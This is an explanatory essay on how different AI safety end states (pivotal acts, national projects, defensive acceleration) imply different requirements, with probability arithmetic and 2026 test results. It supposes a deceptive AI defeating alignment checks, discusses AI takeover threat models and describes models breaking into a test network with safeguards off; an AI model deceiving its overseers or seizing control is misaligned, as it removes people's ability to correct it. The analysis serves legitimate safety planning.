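# How the choice of end state changes the list of requirements for AI safety

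## Working backwards from a safe outcome to a list of requirements

AI safety is the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Much of the research is about superintelligence, a possible future AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Its developers might fail at alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody can check. People might also use such a system to attack others or seize power.

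Most authors who write about these dangers start from the present and consider what could go wrong. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI governance, noted in a post on scenario planning that far fewer have tried to describe how things go right. Those who do begin with an end state, a situation in which the danger from AI is low and stays low. An end state and a path to it make up a success story, which some authors call a "theory of victory". A requirement is a condition that must hold for the story to work. People picture different end states, and a requirement of one story may be irrelevant or even harmful to another.

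### Backchaining and backcasting

Backchaining means starting from an end state and repeatedly asking what must be true just before it, until you reach something people can work on now. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* gives an example set in a fictional AI company, OpenBrain. The goal is that nobody builds an unsafe superintelligence. One step back, OpenBrain must decide to slow down or add safeguards when it has a dangerous system. Two steps back, its leaders need a warning from people they listen to, who would probably be their own testing team rather than outsiders, according to the essay. Three steps back, the team needs a test that will detect a dangerous ability if the system has one, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and people can start designing that test now.

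Every link in the chain is a claim that might be false. The author thinks the least certain one is that a company would really change course because of a bad test result, and sees much less value in the job for anyone who doubts it. Even a sound chain doesn't prove that its last step is a good use of time. In the same essay, the author reasons back from international coordination to the support of politicians, then to public opinion, and finally to talking about extinction with friends and family. The author accepts every link but still asks whether writing to a local representative would do more.

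Energy policy has an older, related method called backcasting. John B. Robinson coined the term in *Energy backcasting* (1982), and *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014) reports that he credited Amory Lovins, who had been reasoning backwards about energy since the 1970s. Robinson asked how to reach a desirable energy future, rather than which future was likely, as forecasters did. Geurs and van Wee report that he worked back from the end-point both to check that the future was physically feasible and to find the policies needed to reach it.

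Damsø and colleagues applied a version of the method to the Danish region of Zealand, and their figures show how an end state leads to a requirement. They wanted the region to run entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. Without intervention, demand would rise from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187 in 2050, while local renewable sources could supply about 129. Energy saving therefore became a requirement, and the team estimated that efficiency measures could bring demand down to 75. They had also ruled out importing biomass, because growing it could damage land elsewhere. If they had allowed imports, the region could have managed with less saving, so the requirement depended as much on the chosen end state as on physical limits.

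*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop in Washington on 12 June 2024, where RAND, an American research organisation, and the Long Run Institute tried backcasting on AI. The twelve participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. The organisers gave them two pictures of a flourishing world in 2045. In one, a public AI tool gathers opinions so that billions of people can decide directly on matters from local government to treaties. In the other, people with AI-enhanced bodies live in harmony with people without them. Each group imagined that it had written a bestseller in 2045 about how such a world came about, and a journalist interviewed its spokesperson. The groups had to say which actions between 2025 and 2030 had been decisive, and what surprises had helped or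 hindered.

One group did build a chain, in which patients demand AI implants to treat chronic disease, regulators approve them, and the treatments then go beyond repairing what illness has damaged. But both groups spent much of the morning disputing the future they had been given, including whether AI would really multiply the world economy by twenty and whether people would be content with a ten-hour working week. Lempert and colleagues concluded that future workshops should let participants write their own scenarios. An earlier RAND exercise on ending road deaths in the United States had avoided this problem by inviting people who already shared the goal. That approach would not suit AI safety, because its experts disagree about the end state. The organisers also left out existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin to humanity's prospects), so the workshop is weak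 evidence of how well backcasting works for a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 variant of this method. Forty-six people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international bodies worked back from two possible versions of the 2030 economy, one disrupted slowly by AI and one quickly. They were looking for actions worth taking in 2026 whichever future arrived, rather than ways to reach either one. Participants discussing the United States generally favoured job training in both futures, while those discussing the rest of the world more often thought it useful mainly in the slow one.

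One reason to work backwards from an outcome is that there are too many possible futures to test a strategy against each one. A study by Kilian and colleagues, cited in Convergence Analysis's post on scenario planning, listed 14 uncertain features of AI's future, such as how widely the systems spread and who leads in developing them. Combining their possible values gave 15,116,544 scenarios. A planner who starts from one outcome needs to consider only the paths that lead to it.

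The same narrowing can do damage. Before the Second World War, the Japanese navy planned for a single decisive battle with the American fleet. It worked backwards from that battle to the types of ship it should build, and neglected the defence of its own merchant shipping. Chess players study endings, but in the middle of a game they mostly build up general advantages, because the opponent can usually prevent one particular checkmate. A guide from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet warns that people still tend to be optimistic even when they work backwards.

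### What a success story must contain

In a later post, Convergence Analysis divides a success story into an "endgame", its word for the end state, and a strategy for getting there. The history of nuclear weapons shows why the two need separate treatment. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that a single international authority must control all atomic bombs. He thought the United States should use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm, with a short war or two if necessary. Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but he rejected preventive war and hoped that the Soviet bloc would eventually accept an offer to join. Their end states were similar, but Russell's strategy required a large American lead, while Einstein's required Soviet consent.

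Convergence Analysis sets two tests for an end state, existential security and optionality, and two for a strategy, plausibility and prescriptiveness.

Existential security means that AI poses only a negligible existential risk, either permanently or at least until people have had time to decide carefully what should come next. A small but constant risk does not qualify, because it accumulates. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* each year, the chance of avoiding one for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the average time until catastrophe is 1/*p* years. Convergence Analysis asks for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. A yearly risk of one in a thousand would meet that standard, with an average of 1,000 years to failure, and would give a 90% chance of a safe century but only a 37% chance of a safe millennium. The standard is therefore weaker than "negligible"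 suggests, though it would give people time to think. Convergence Analysis does not think nuclear deterrence provides existential security, because it works only as long as the leaders of nuclear powers behave rationally.

An end state preserves optionality if it leaves humanity free to choose a different one later. A world dictatorship that suppressed every dangerous AI project might be very secure, but it would not leave humanity that freedom.

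A strategy is plausible if it could happen. Convergence Analysis rejects as implausible a plan to persuade all the major AI companies to voluntarily stop at once. A strategy is prescriptive if it specifies what people should do. An unforeseen technical barrier might permanently halt AI progress, but "getting lucky" in this way isn't prescriptive because it gives nobody anything to do. BlueDot Impact's *What makes a good AI safety plan* criticizes existing plans for much the same faults: "everyone will just cooperate" is implausible, and "solve alignment somehow" doesn't specify what to do.

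Plausibility is the hardest of the four tests to apply consistently. Readers who think a treaty between the United States and China is hopeless will rule out different stories than readers who think alignment is hopeless, and both groups will believe that only the realistic stories are left.

### Necessary conditions and substitutes

A list of requirements is of little use without knowing how its items fit together. A condition is necessary if the story fails without it. A set of conditions is jointly sufficient if the story succeeds whenever all of them hold. Two conditions are substitutes if either will do. For example, a story might need A, B, and either C or D. It then fails without A, but can still succeed without C if D holds.

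*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* applies this reasoning to the safety plan that Google published in April 2025, which the post's author considered the best from any leading AI company at the time. The plan relies in part on AI systems to help align their more capable successors. The author counts eight conditions on which it depends:

1. AI capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
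2. Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
3. Google, or somebody else, can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests can bring out a dangerous capability if a model has one.
5. Google can align the AI that does the alignment research, or can easily spot misalignment in it, or can use it safely without aligning it.
6. Google will devote enough computing power to alignment research when more profitable uses compete for it.
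7. An AI capable enough to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat.
8. An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment at all.

Suppose that each of the eight conditions has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all eight hold is then 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so the plan is more likely to fail than to succeed even though each condition is likely to hold. For the whole plan to have a 90% chance of success, each condition would need a probability of nearly 99%.

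Alternatives raise the chance of success. If each of the eight conditions had an independent substitute that was also 90% likely, at least one of each pair would hold 99% of the time, and the plan would succeed 92% of the time. Backing up just one condition would raise the total only from 43% to 47%, which is why the post calls for multiple whole plans that rest on different conditions. Three independent plans with a 43% chance each would give about an 82% chance that at least one works.

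These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that the conditions are independent. But the first two tend to hold or fail together, because predictable progress makes it more likely that there will be enough time for safeguards. If eight conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold can be anywhere from 20% to 90%, depending on how they are linked. Having several ways to meet a condition also helps less when those ways are linked. Condition 5 can be met in three ways, but an AI skilled at deception could defeat all three at once. According to a footnote in the post, the joint probability is what matters, and counting conditions is only a rough guide to it.

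Each condition may also be less necessary than the author claims. "Enough time" is a matter of degree, and a company with too little of it might still prevent some of the harm. Google's plan includes one line of defence to keep a model from pursuing harmful goals and another to limit the damage if it pursues them anyway. The 43% is best read as an illustration of how confidence falls with each condition a plan depends on, not as an estimate of Google's chances.

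### Six questions for every success story

Five end states cover most of the debate:

- A pivotal act: one project uses a powerful AI for a single large action that removes the danger from other AI projects.
- Defensive acceleration: technologies that protect stay ahead of those that attack.
- A coordinated slowdown: leading states agree to develop AI more slowly, with superintelligence still the destination.
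- An indefinite halt: states agree to stop development above a capability limit for decades or longer.
- Muddling through: existing institutions deal with risks one at a time, with no designed end state.

Advocates of different end states use different terms, and many leave the awkward requirements unstated. Asking the same six questions about each end state makes these omissions easier to see.

1. Alignment: what must AI systems be trusted to do? A story in which an AI carries out a world-changing task with nobody able to check its work needs far more trust than one in which AI drafts research for people to review.

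2. Time: how long must the work take, and how much of a lead is needed? A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival. Some stories depend on one, while others need extra years for everybody.

3. Access: who may hold the models and the knowledge of how to build them? Much turns on the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because whoever copies them has the model.

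4. Coordination: who must agree with whom? The answer may be a handful of executives or most of the world's governments. Where rivals must keep a promise, it includes verification, the means by which each side checks that the others are keeping it.

5. Defence: what protection must the world have against AI that escapes control or falls into the wrong hands? Examples are secure software and the ability to contain an epidemic quickly.

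6. Aftermath: what keeps things safe once the plan has worked? Existential security and optionality both apply here, since whatever prevents a relapse must last without becoming a tyranny.

The answers within a story constrain one another. A society that can produce a vaccine within weeks can let more people have a model that can do virology. A project that keeps its model weights secret has fewer outsiders to check its alignment work, so it must be able to trust its own checks.

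## A pivotal act: one project uses its lead to end the danger

In this scenario, one AI project gets far enough ahead to stop all the others, which gives people years or decades to solve alignment properly and decide what should come next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case for this strategy in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, though Yudkowsky expects it to go well beyond them.

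### What counts as a pivotal act

The entry *Pivotal act* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia where Yudkowsky and others wrote about alignment, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021 researchers were using it for events that secure a good outcome or drastically raise the chance of one. Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace, which stands for a superintelligence, turns up. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while one that raised it from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal. Curing cancer doesn't count either, because the dealing would continue.

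One of Arbital's examples of a pivotal act is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. In one day they could do about 27 years of work on alignment, but every rival project would still be running. *AGI Ruin* uses the term more narrowly, for an act that prevents other people from building an AGI that destroys the world.

### Why one careful project is not enough

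Yudkowsky's argument starts from how quickly knowledge and computing power spread. He expects that two years after the leading project can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker groups with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power. If all the big developers held back, they would only postpone the problem, unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere.

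A developer that makes its own AI safe has therefore dealt with only one of the dangers. If five others follow, each with an independent 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that all five avoid it is only about 33%. The leader could improve the odds by giving away its safety methods, and if these were cheap and reliable, most developers would have little reason to refuse them. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that one refusal is enough for catastrophe. He noted in 2022 that the heads of some large AI labs openly disdained talk of AGI safety.

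Yudkowsky thinks no pivotal act is modest enough for a weak, safe AI to perform. He argues that if people could already stop every dangerous project, they wouldn't need to wait for AI. The AI must therefore do something that people can't do or even work out for themselves, and an AI that capable is no longer weak enough for its weakness to make it safe.

This step is less secure than it looks, because governments know how to close a chip factory and lack only the will to do it together. Yudkowsky acknowledges the opposition but treats it as fixed. If enough governments changed their minds, they could stop the dangerous projects without superhuman help. He has since urged them to do so in a *Time* essay, quoted by Convergence Analysis, that calls for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

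### Working back from the act

The end state is a world in which no rival can build a dangerous AI, and the leading project's AI must bring it about. Yudkowsky's usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train most large AI models. He doesn't recommend doing this. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power the real act would need, and he uses it to test alignment proposals by asking whether they could align an AI able to hunt down every such chip in the world.

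He would accept an AI that carried out such a task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but the AI must meet even this standard on the first attempt at a dangerous level of ability. Developers can run as many trials as they like on weaker systems, but some problems may show up only in stronger ones. They also cannot practise the act itself, because people would notice the first failed attempt to burn all the GPUs.

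Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* proposes making the problem smaller by building an AI that follows orders of limited scope, each of which it can complete with limited effort, instead of pursuing long-term goals on its own. The AI can stop to ask its users what they meant, and its designers can keep it no more powerful than the task requires. They have to teach it only what counts as doing the task safely, not everything people value. Even that involves unsolved problems. For example, an AI ordered to paint one car pink must do so with few side effects and without going on to fill the universe with pink cars. According to Arbital, limiting the AI to tasks might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one.

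In the comments on that entry, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that the restriction helps much. He argued that an AI that consults people about every medium- or long-term decision would be at a big disadvantage against one that predicts their answers, and that a good predictor wouldn't expect its user to give an order that leads to the user's death. Yudkowsky replied that such a system might seek out exactly those fatal proposals that people would approve by mistake. They didn't resolve the disagreement, but Christiano's point about the disadvantage matters even if Yudkowsky is right about safety, because a project with a slower AI needs a longer lead.

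That lead must cover everything between building the AI and finishing the act. If the nearest rival is six months behind, and the project needs four months to check its AI and three to plan and carry out the act, it is a month short. It can make up the month by checking less, but that defeats the purpose. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario about how to delay superintelligence, doesn't expect the winner of the present race to have much of a lead, or to slow down voluntarily to reduce the danger. If the group is right, the plan fails for lack of time, however well task-directed AI works.

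Secrecy protects the lead. A rival who steals the model weights catches up at once and can remove any restrictions the designers built in, while published methods help rivals more gradually. But secrecy also limits outside checks on alignment and prevents the project from sharing its safety methods if they reveal how to build the AI.

The project needs no agreement with its rivals, which is much of the plan's appeal. It does need its staff to stay loyal, and its host government must either approve or not find out. If the act succeeds, the rest of the world needs few new defences. Until then, the project must defend itself, because anyone who learns of the plan has a reason to attack its data centres.

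After the act, the project's leaders have an AI that obeys them and that nobody else can resist. Arbital calls this a moral hazard and notes that it lasts as long as they use the AI. The AI Futures Project expects a similar situation if today's companies manage to align their systems. A tiny group, or even one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months, and some of their options would amount to taking over the world.

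The act doesn't produce a lasting end state by itself, either. People can make new chips, so somebody must keep preventing dangerous projects until a better arrangement is ready. Thomas Cederborg argued in a 2024 LessWrong post that shutting down every competitor might not gain the winners much time, because they could still face "internal time pressure". Before the act, the project therefore needs to decide who will control the AI afterwards, how others can hold those people to account, and when they must give up that control.

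### When a government runs the project

Convergence Analysis describes a version of this scenario that ends with an "AI leviathan", a well-controlled AI or AI-equipped agency with the power to stop anyone else from developing dangerous AI. The first developer to build advanced AI could impose it by force or by superhuman diplomacy, much as Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to use its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Several developers could also create it together, which would require an agreement among them instead of one project's lead.

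Whether to build a leviathan should depend on how its chance of success compares with that of an ordinary moratorium, and on how bad each kind of failure would be. Convergence Analysis makes the wrong comparison when it says a leviathan isn't worth building if the first advanced AI is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of having bad goals and a moratorium has a 20% chance of success. Under that rule, the leviathan isn't worth building, although it would work 70% of the time if alignment were the only obstacle. The failures also differ, because people who fail to agree on a moratorium may still be able to try something else, while a leviathan with bad goals may leave nobody to do so.

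A leviathan could also make its designers' mistakes permanent. Samuel Hammond, who wrote a series of essays on AI and state power, proposes a "bounded leviathan" that people could still control. Those controls would preserve humanity's options but also weaken enforcement, because, as Convergence Analysis points out, malicious or unwise people might exploit them.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team examined a national version in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). In its "US National Project" scenario, the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development worldwide. The team based the scenario on stories told by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It lists seven challenges. The project must:

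- keep its lead over other countries
- keep advanced AI away from terrorists
- avoid war
- overcome any limits of hardware or software
- avoid building a misaligned AI
- turn its lead in AI into a decisive advantage over other actors
- prevent an authoritarian seizure of power at home.

The sixth is easy to overlook. Having the best model doesn't by itself stop anyone else from building one, so the project still needs a way to use its model to stop them.

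Government ownership does not make alignment easier, and the team rates the risk of losing control of the AI as high. A state's clearest advantage is in controlling access. It can merge competing companies, classify their methods and restrict who uses the models, and the team rates the risk of misuse as low. Physical security is harder to achieve. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres rely on Chinese-made components that could be used for spying or sabotage, and that most AI chips are manufactured and packaged in Taiwan. Moving these supply chains to the United States would take years, and a government that waited for them could lose its lead.

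Coordination becomes easier at home, where a government can order rivals to stop, but more dangerous abroad, where disabling another country's data centres may start a war. The team rates the risks of war and of permanent bad government as high. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* asks American readers to imagine the positions reversed, with China's public models about six months ahead, rumours of far better ones in secret, and Beijing refusing to discuss AI governance. An American president in that position would feel strong pressure to act before it was too late, and there is little reason to expect Chinese leaders to be more patient.

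AI 2040's Plan B begins with that conflict. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), describes it as fighting China by sabotaging rival projects to gain time. The sabotage is supposed to create the lead that a project in Yudkowsky's story needs before it can act against its rivals. An AI-generated podcast, *AI 2040 Plan B*, gives a second-hand account of the details. The president puts all American AI development into one project and leads a coalition of willing countries. The sabotage escalates from cyberattacks to physical strikes, and by 2031 the president must choose between handing control to superhuman AIs and going to war. According to the podcast, the AI Futures Project considers even a well-run Plan B worse than a deal with China or a complete shutdown.

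*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* discusses the idea that if the United States and China could each wreck the other's projects, neither could build superintelligence without at least the other's tacit consent. Whether that would hold depends on how credible the threat of sabotage is. Plan B needs an imbalance in which the United States can sabotage Chinese projects and protect its own.

### Many actors instead of one

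Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), which restates an earlier post against "pivotal act intentions", he imagines a lab that plans to burn everyone else's GPUs. Other labs would fear that the lab might destroy the world by mistake, and would race to perform their own pivotal act first. The lab would also have to hire people willing to violate property law and national borders. Its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company for a different idea of the greater good.

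If Critch is right, a project that announces its plan shortens the lead it depends on. A project that hides its plan avoids this only until the plan leaks, and meanwhile outsiders can't judge whether its leaders deserve so much power. Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act, and sees that as a reason no single actor should attempt one.

Critch still wants a large change of course, but through a "pivotal process" in which many institutions each do a part. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to shut down computers that appear to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if companies designed the devices and governments chose to install them. The process would change the world piece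 by piece, with less cause for alarm. A comment on *Pivotal acts means something specific* (2022) makes a similar but more general point, that people seldom make complex systems safer through heroic actions.

A process of this kind removes several requirements and adds others. No single project needs a large lead, a secret plan or staff who will break the law, and the world doesn't have to trust one small group with the result. But governments must agree on what counts as a rogue AI, allow the devices on their territory and decide what to do about countries that refuse. The monitoring system must also be secure. One reader of Critch's post worried about this because software that can recognise a rogue AI would have to be complex and frequently updated, and a very capable AI could probably hack it. Another reader asked whether a device in the United States would fire at a suspected rogue AI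 in China or Russia.

Yudkowsky replied to the post. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. The criticism is fair for this example, because a country that doesn't want foreign monitors in its data centres will object whether one institution sends them or fifty do.

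A process may also be too slow. If five more projects can destroy the world two years after the first, governments would have to negotiate, build and install the whole system in roughly that time. Critch argues that trying would be safer and more practical than a pivotal act, but doesn't promise that it would succeed. Governments could also begin before superhuman AI exists, so they may have longer than two years. Even a partly finished process would help, since a more secure internet is useful whether or not anyone installs the pulse devices. A pivotal act that fails halfway, however, might leave the world with angry rivals and a dangerous AI at large.

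### Who still defends a pivotal act

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, reported that MIRI and related organisations had become more interested in sponsoring technical work on task-directed AI. In mid-2023, however, MIRI began to shift towards policy and public communication, and its governance team now argues for an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. The team thinks a US National Project would be unacceptably dangerous to pursue because some of the challenges it faces look so hard. In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted in July 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI also favours a shutdown. He expects people who use AI to help with alignment work to converge on wrong answers.

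The idea that one side should win and then use its power well now appears mainly in arguments about national projects. *America's Superintelligence Project* focuses on how to secure such a project, though it allows that superintelligence may prove uncontrollable. The AI Futures Project suspects that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind carry on partly because each considers himself a lesser evil than Xi Jinping or a rival chief executive. Even if this guess is right, good intentions meet only one of the requirements. The winner would still need a large enough lead and a way to stop everyone else.

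### The completed list

1. Alignment: the AI must carry out one bounded but extremely powerful task safely at the first attempt. This holds for a company and a government alike.

2. Time: the lead must be long enough to check the AI, plan the act and complete it. A government needs that lead over other countries, and under Plan B it tries to create one by sabotage.

3. Access: the weights, the methods and probably the plan must stay secret. A government can enforce secrecy by law but must also secure its supply chain.

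4. Coordination: the project needs no prior agreement with rivals. A company needs its own government to approve or stay unaware, and a government needs to avoid war.

5. Defence: the project must survive theft, sabotage and attack until the act is complete. The rest of the world needs little new protection unless the act fails.

6. Aftermath: the operators must be trustworthy. They need a plan, made in advance, for keeping dangerous projects stopped, answering to others and eventually giving up their power.

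## Defensive technology acceleration: protection stays ahead of attack

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, complained in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that too many plans to save the world give a small group extreme power and trust it to behave well. A pivotal act is one such plan. His alternative is defensive acceleration, or d/acc: speeding up protective technologies so that they stay ahead of offensive ones. If it works, many people, companies and countries will have powerful AI, but none will be able to do catastrophic harm with it.

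The name plays on "effective accelerationism" (e/acc), a movement that wants faster technological progress in general. Buterin shares some of its enthusiasm but wants people to choose which technologies they speed up. The "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic", because he doesn't want protection to depend on a central authority.

### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to do harm compared with preventing it. Buterin thinks it affects how people govern themselves as well as how safe they are. He argues that Switzerland could leave so much power to its cantons partly because its mountains made it hard to invade, while the open Eurasian steppe had the opposite effect. Where attack is easy, he expects either constant conflict or a protector who takes power and keeps it. Technology can provide some of the same protection as mountains. If laboratories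 can make vaccines quickly, for example, governments have less reason to restrict people who might spread a disease.

Convergence Analysis traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2002 for "differential technological development", which means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes the related argument that society should adapt to advanced AI as well as restrict what AI systems can do.

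Buterin also ran nine small polls across three online platforms, asking whether people would rather let a single group monopolise advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them. These polls are weak evidence about the general public, but they illustrate how any plan with one controller could meet opposition. D/acc avoids this problem, but it requires protecting everyone against many possible attackers.

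### Working back from a failed pandemic

In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042. The day after scientists identify the genetic sequence of a new virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Within weeks, any modern medical facility should be able to make a vaccine from public instructions. Most people do nothing special at first, because filters and ventilation already clean the air indoors. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and two months later the outbreak is over.

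An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If 60% of people neither caught nor passed on the virus, the outbreak would shrink if each case would otherwise infect fewer than 2.5 people, since 40% of 2.5 is one. Measles spreads much faster than that, so against a similar virus the filters would have to cut transmission by a larger factor than protecting 60% of people does.

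Several things must therefore be in place before the virus appears. Owners must have installed the filters, people must have testers and trust them, and local facilities must have the equipment to make a vaccine. Other domains need similar preparation, and Buterin matches three of them to the ways in which an AI might take over the world:

- Cyber defence, in case it hacks computers. Examples are secure chips in phones, programs that run in isolation from one another, and login methods that don't rely on passwords.
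- Biological defence, in case it creates a plague. Besides filters and vaccines, this includes monitoring wastewater for viruses and developing cheap tests.
- Information defence, in case it persuades people to trust it or to distrust one another. Buterin's favourite example is Community Notes, a fact-checking system on Twitter that favours notes approved by people across the political spectrum.

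He separates the second kind of digital threat from the first by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Almost everyone will agree that a person who empties somebody else's account is a thief, but they may not agree on which side of a political argument is spreading lies. Information defence therefore has the vaguest requirements of the three.

Defenders must also get strong models before attackers do. A developer can offer early access to hospitals, power companies and makers of widely used software, but somebody must decide who counts as a defender. An American developer that admits only American customers leaves hospitals elsewhere exposed, while one that admits everyone who asks will let attackers in too. Either way, the developer gains some of the central power that d/acc is supposed to avoid.

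Convergence Analysis treats defensive acceleration as an end state in its own right and judges it secure if defence stays ahead indefinitely. It would also leave humanity's options open, because people could postpone a dangerous technology until protection was ready rather than give it up permanently. Convergence Analysis is less sure about how to reach this end state, because companies follow profit, which doesn't always lead to good defences, and people can't always tell in advance whether a technology will mainly help attackers or defenders. Governments could fund defensive research, reward companies that do it and ban some offensive technologies. But a ban that depends on other countries doing the same has the same problems as a moratorium.

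### How much time defenders have

The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between learning what a new AI capability will let attackers do and that capability becoming widely available to them. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other malicious actors. Toner thinks this will become harder every year. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end laptop a couple of years later. Buterin puts the interval at about five years. Toner would use the time to strengthen society's defences. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary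 Government Intervention?* also favours this over relying on a single chokepoint.

Let *L* be the number of months by which open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best models in some dangerous ability. Let *P* be the number of months that defenders need to develop and deploy protection against it. If they start when the best models first acquire the ability, they finish in time only if

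*P* < *L*.

Suppose *L* is 12 months. If protection takes nine months, defenders finish three months before the ability becomes freely available. If it takes 18, attackers have six months to use the ability before protection is complete.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Researchers can forecast a dangerous ability *F* months before it arrives, and developers can delay its open release by *D* months. The condition then becomes

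*P* < *L* + *F* + *D*.

Four months' warning and a three-month delay would give defenders 19 months, when they need 18. But a forecast helps only if somebody acts on it.

*L* varies with the ability and *P* with the defence. Buterin hopes that a vaccine could eventually reach people around the world within a month of an outbreak, whereas installing new ventilation in a country's schools would take years. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens. If it began that spring, it would end in about 2027 on the laptop interval that Toner gives, which leaves little time for construction work, or in about 2030 on Buterin's interval.

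*P* also does not show that adoption is gradual. If organisations fixed a tenth of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 53% would still be vulnerable after six months and 28% after a year. It would take 44 months to get below 1%. Gradual adoption matters less for an epidemic, which can die out while many people remain unprotected, than for a power grid that an attacker can bring down through one neglected computer. A security update can even make things worse for those who install it last, because attackers can study it to find the flaw that it fixes.

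The condition covers only attackers who have to wait for an open model. A government with its own leading AI project doesn't have to wait, and neither does a thief who copies the weights of the best model, so *L* is zero for both.

### Results for attackers and defenders in 2026

In April 2026, an AI model first completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. The institute then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

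The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Even at several times that price, a criminal group could afford to try thousands of companies.

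The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company might have noticed the intruder within five hours. But safeguards offer little protection once a similar model can be downloaded, because its users can remove them. After the results came out, the National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now, Ana Maria Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

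The two announcements came less than eight months apart. If a jump of that size came every eight months and organisations needed two years to respond to each one, they would always have three responses under way. Two results can't establish a steady pace, but they show why meeting the timing condition once is not enough.

Defenders also had a striking result in October. Software developers often look for bugs by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can find bugs but can't show that none remain. Formal verification can, by proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified for every input the proof covers. Formal verification used to take experts years of work, which made it impractical for most projects.

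Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company worked with Theorem, a formal verification firm, to turn existing fuzz tests into proofs. Its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs ran to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). No person could read that much, but nobody needs to, because a small program checks each proof and rejects it if any step is wrong, so the AI can make mistakes and try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

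The guarantees are narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 ways of running the code, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs are about compiled code, so they don't automatically apply to versions compiled for other processors.

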